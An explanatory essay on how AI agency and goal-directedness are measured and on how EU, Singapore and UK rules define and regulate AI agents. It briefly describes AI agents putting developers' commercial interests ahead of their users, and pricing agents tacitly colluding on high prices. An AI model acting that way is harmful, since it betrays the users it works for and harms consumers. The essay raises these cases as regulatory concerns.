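The score is how much better this model predicts the mouse's moves than a coin toss does. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to those moves, minus the same average for a coin toss. The model's average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the coin toss's is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

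This score needs no prior probability that the mouse is an agent, but it does need a baseline of random behaviour. Against that baseline, a simple mechanism that always turns towards the cheese scores as high as a clever mouse.

The score also depends on which goal is tested. In a grid-world experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The best policy's score for reaching that area fell, because success had become easier and was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the policy, the score stayed higher, because the policy headed for the nearest part of the area, which fitted a narrower goal well.

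A system's score also depends on the situations in which researchers observe it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them into different parts of the environment.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. One of its examples replaces the cheese with a black hole, so the mouse ends up there whichever way it moves, and random behaviour is as good as any other. This is not much of a problem for the score. It would be zero if every move had the same value, and zero seems right when behaviour gives no evidence of a goal.

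Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. If there is only one piece of cheese and the mouse is always hungry, all three goals predict the same behaviour. An experimenter can tell them apart by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but has to decide which new situations to test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests AI agents in altered environments and on tasks with several goals, and also probes the agents' internal representations.

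### Facts within a frame

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. But how well a model fits is a matter of fact. In the example with likelihoods of 0.08 and 0.02, anyone who accepts them and an even prior must also accept the posterior probability of 0.80.

Velocity is relative in the same way. If a passenger walks forward on a train moving at 100 km/h, the passenger's speed might be 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, but someone who measures 8 km/h relative to the train has made a mistake.

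Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo give a more technical example in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its environment.) They ask when an observer can interpret a machine as updating its beliefs consistently and pursuing its goals optimally. Whether such an interpretation exists depends only on the machine, not on the observer or the machine's actual environment. The environment doesn't matter because the beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. If an interpretation exists, the observer still chooses whether to use it.

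The comparison with velocity is limited because no general rule converts a verdict about agency from one frame to another, whereas anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one of the passenger's speeds into the other. The intrinsic and predictive accounts can also disagree about the same system. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short, so the network is a strong candidate for agency on the predictive account. It is not an agent on the intrinsic account, because winning at Go does nothing to maintain it. A biologist studying how organisms stay alive has reason to prefer the intrinsic verdict, but the predictive one is more useful to an opponent trying to guess the program's next move.

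## What the thesis means for laws and policies on AI agents

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* does not discuss law or policy. Abel and colleagues expect their claim to matter to the disciplines that study agents, but their follow-up questions are about reinforcement learning and cognitive science. Lawmakers and regulators usually use a definition to settle which systems are agents. If the thesis is right, anyone who writes such a definition has to choose where a system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what its goal is and what counts as adapting, or leave those choices to whoever applies the definition.

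### The choices inside a legal definition

The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared thirteen official and advisory documents on agentic AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. They include the EU's binding AI Act and a voluntary framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), the documents share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight, accountability and transparency, which seems to hide sharp differences in what the rules do.

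The Act defines an "AI system", which is a broader category than an agent. The table shows the wording from the European Commission's *Article 3* page next to the description of an agent in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

| Choice | EU AI Act: "AI system" | Singapore: AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | "a machine-based system" | Eight components, including the model, its memory and its tools |
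| Source of action | "varying levels of autonomy" | "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" |
| Goal | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "a user-defined goal" |
| Adaptation | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Can "adapt to new information" |

"Machine-based" excludes users and company staff from the system, but it leaves open whether a model's search tool or stored notes are part of it. IMDA's framework is more specific about the core components, and version 1.5 added logging and controls, such as a requirement for human approval. This changed the boundary of existing systems without any change to their software. IMDA also notes that one agent can call another as a tool, so the boundary of a supervising agent may include several others.

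Both texts treat the source of action as a matter of degree. According to IMDA, an agent's autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. The same software therefore has less autonomy when a person must approve every payment than when nobody has to.

The texts differ most on goals. An observer has to infer an implicit objective from behaviour, which brings back the problem that any behaviour fits some goal. A user-defined goal is easier to identify, but it comes from outside the system, so on the intrinsic account it would not make the system an agent. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), China's guidelines of May 2026 define agents by autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, a list that does not include a goal.

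The word "may" in the EU definition makes adaptation optional. A trained network whose weights never change after release can therefore still be an AI system under the Act, even if a strict standard for adaptation would rule it out as an agent in Abel and colleagues' sense. IMDA's phrase leaves open whether any new output counts as adapting or whether only a new rule does.

These definitions still need interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) say that the definition should not be applied "mechanically" and that each system must be assessed on its own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, which settles who decides but leaves open how to choose a frame, the question Abel and colleagues raise.

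### A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing

Suppose a customer asks a company's shopping agent to reorder printer ink for under £40. The company's search tool puts sellers who pay commission at the top, and the first listing has no information about which printers the ink fits. The agent's language model picks that listing. The company lets the agent spend up to £50 without asking the customer, so a payment tool charges the customer £35 straight away. The ink does not fit the printer.

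If we draw the boundary around the language model, the search results are part of its environment. The model is the source of the listing choice, since it could have checked whether the ink would fit. It is less clearly the source of the purchase, because it only produced text that another program acted on.

If the boundary also includes the tools, the system itself bought the ink, and the gap in the search results becomes a fault inside the system. The commission rule and the £50 limit still come from outside it.

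A boundary around the company's whole service includes the staff who set that rule and that limit. The company is then the source of the purchase, and the model and tools are part of how it acted.

All three descriptions cover the same chain of events. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the narrower two, because better instructions might fix the model's mistake and a fuller listing might fix the tool's. A court deciding who owes the customer £35 will care more about the company. But agreeing on the source of the action does not determine who should pay. A shop can owe a refund for a faulty kettle, for example, whether or not the kettle counts as an agent.

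Whether the purchase succeeded also depends on whose goal is used to judge it. It failed by the customer's standard, but it succeeded if the goal was to earn commission. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that AI agents may put the interests of their developers and deployers ahead of their users', and recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that offer agents to consumers.

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* approaches the same conflict through an older legal meaning of "agent": someone who "acts for or represents another", as a lawyer or estate agent does. Abel and colleagues mean something different by agency. A law could require the supplier of a shopping program to put customers first even if the program didn't meet their conditions for being an agent.

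### Who should decide, and whether anyone has to

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is something people attribute to each other and to things, not a property of an individual system, and that the attribution can change with the observer and the setting. Some of their evidence comes from the grammar of languages with ergative marking, such as Samoan. Speakers of these languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which can give anthropologists clues about whom a speaker treats as an agent.

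Like Abel and colleagues, they deny that agency depends on the system alone, but they see no use in measuring it better. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's view that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", and would rather ask when people start to treat something as an agent.

Timaite and Castelle worry that a company has an incentive to persuade the public that its model is an agent, because the public may then blame the model for what goes wrong. The company that sold the printer ink, for example, would benefit from the narrowest boundary. They propose regulatory "social licensing" of supposedly agentic models. The term comes from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who study how people come to treat an AI system as an agent that must answer for its actions.

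Companies can influence what people treat as an agent, which is a problem for an account that bases agency on attribution. If advertising persuades nearly everyone to treat the shopping program as an agent, the account seems to imply that it is one, and it becomes hard to say what the advertising got wrong. Licensing would also give a public body a say. But that body would need grounds for its decisions, and some of them would have to be facts about the program itself, such as its ability to place an order overnight, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

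Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, wants researchers to agree on a definition, partly because policymakers may otherwise rely on obsolete or incomplete ones. Bent sets three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the state of its environment that persists between interactions. Systems that pass then get a level, from threshold to advanced, on each of five dimensions:

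- environmental interaction
- learning and adaptation
- autonomy
- goal complexity
- temporal coherence

Bent calls the result "agenticness", to keep it apart from the philosophical concept of agency.

A graded profile is more informative than a yes or no because it would distinguish a program that reorders one brand of ink from one that runs a household's finances. But before anyone can apply the minimum requirements, they have to decide which components count as part of the system. If the shopping agent keeps its notes on past orders in a separate database, the language model alone fails, because it produces text and retains nothing between requests, but the system passes when the database and payment tool are included.

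A standards body could make everyone's results comparable by specifying the boundary, but regulators may not all want the same one because their aims differ. On Backer's reading, the EU's rules aim to protect fundamental rights, Singapore's to protect market integrity, and the advice from the Five Eyes intelligence partners to protect computer systems. A security agency has reason to include every tool that an attacker could reach, while a consumer regulator may have no interest in most of them.

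Four UK regulators take an approach that depends less on the definition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission's Office and Ofcom work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, covers how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) describes the technology as a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent acting on users' behalf, but a firm's duties do not depend on that description.

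On 24 November, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to an AI agent "as to any other product or service", so an agent's autonomy does not reduce its supplier's duties. Suppliers must explain the agent's risks and limits and let customers easily control how much it does without asking. The terms must not surprise customers about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". Meta changed its terms after discussions with the CMA.

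So in the printer ink example, a regulator can ask whether the company explained the £50 limit and made it easy to change, without first deciding whether the software is an agent. Timaite and Castelle also have much less reason to worry about blame, because the company gains nothing by calling the model an agent.

The approach works best when one company supplies everything. If one firm trained the model, another built the app, a third ran the search tool and a shop wrote the faulty listing, it is no longer obvious which of them is "the supplier". IMDA warns that several actors can be involved at different stages of an agent's life, "diffusing accountability". The latest version of its guidance separates the firms that provide platforms from those that build systems or apps on them.

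Responsibility is also divided among regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data inside a streaming service, a case that could fall to all four UK regulators at once. So the law can avoid defining an agent, but it still has to draw boundaries between companies and decide what each contributed.

### When several agents count as one

Boundaries can also go around groups. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond count a group as a single agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed. Their account is predictive, like those of Orseau and MacDermott, but it covers systems that contain several agents.

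They start with individuals. As in Kenton and colleagues' method, their models contain a variable for each decision and another for the rule behind it. A rule counts as an agent with a certain goal if it is the best rule for achieving that goal however the other rules in the model are set. This definition is too easy to satisfy, because every rule is optimal for a reward that is always zero. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent, which must also respond differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other rules.

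The extra condition excludes anything whose rule never changes, such as an ordinary thermostat, but it still allows the zero reward as a goal. A faulty thermostat whose set point shifts whenever someone alters the building's ventilation would pass, because its rule changes and is still optimal for the zero reward. The definition needs a further restriction on which goals count.

To move from individuals to groups, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model with a simpler one in which a single variable can stand for several. The simpler model is valid if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. This means that changing something in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as summarising the change first and then running the simpler model.

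They prove that such a summary cannot add agency if every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model and the summary does not merge different inputs. Under these conditions, a whole whose parts all follow fixed rules is at most a trivial agent. The second condition matters because a fixed rule can seem to change when two different inputs look the same.

Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward that each action will bring. The actor's objective is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. The researchers prove that a model with a single agent that maximises the reward is still a valid summary of the pair.

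Examining a system as a whole can reveal incentives that inspecting its parts would miss. Suppose one component of a shopping service picks products and another predicts how customers will rate them. If customers in a good mood give higher ratings, the two components together may have an incentive to influence customers' moods, even though neither has one alone.

The second example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country will pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The simple model leaves out the citizens and gives each country a utility:

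U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

Here q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences. If each country does what is best for it given what the others do, then q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

For example, if two countries both have A = 8, B = 1 and D = 0.5, each pollutes 2 units, for a total of 4. If a campaign against pollution lowers A to 4 in the first country, that country's pollution falls to 0.5. The second country's pollution rises to 2.5, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower. The model predicts this reaction without any information about individual voters.

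Jørgensen and colleagues changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate the changes into the countries' new preferences. They compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that predicted no change in pollution.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
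| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first two methods turn a country's citizens into something that behaves much like one agent. The random dictator does not seem to, but Jørgensen and colleagues attribute its poor result to the difficulty of learning the translation. A better translation might improve the result, so it is weaker evidence against collective agency than the other two results are for it.

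A regulator could use a test like this on pricing software. IMDA notes that pricing agents from different companies could watch each other's prices and settle on high ones, even if nobody told them to collude. An investigator could build one model in which each agent maximises its own company's profit and another in which a single agent maximises the joint profit, then see which better predicts how prices respond to a new tax. If the second model predicts better, the investigator has a reason to examine the agents as a group, even if each one looks harmless alone.

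To apply the test, someone has to choose the variables, the form of the group's goal and a standard of rationality, which make up much of what Abel and colleagues put into a frame. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group can count as one agent under one standard of rationality but not under another. In the voting study, they also assumed that the interventions changed only the ratio A/B and left D/B alone, which they knew to be true only for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method. In their simulation, they could change citizens' preferences at will, while a regulator might have only a few past tax changes to learn from.

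The regulator would also have to decide how accurate the single-agent model must be before the group counts as one agent, because 88.6% is an improvement over a baseline, not a legal threshold. Even if the joint-profit model predicted the prices best, the law would still need a way to determine which of the companies had broken a rule.
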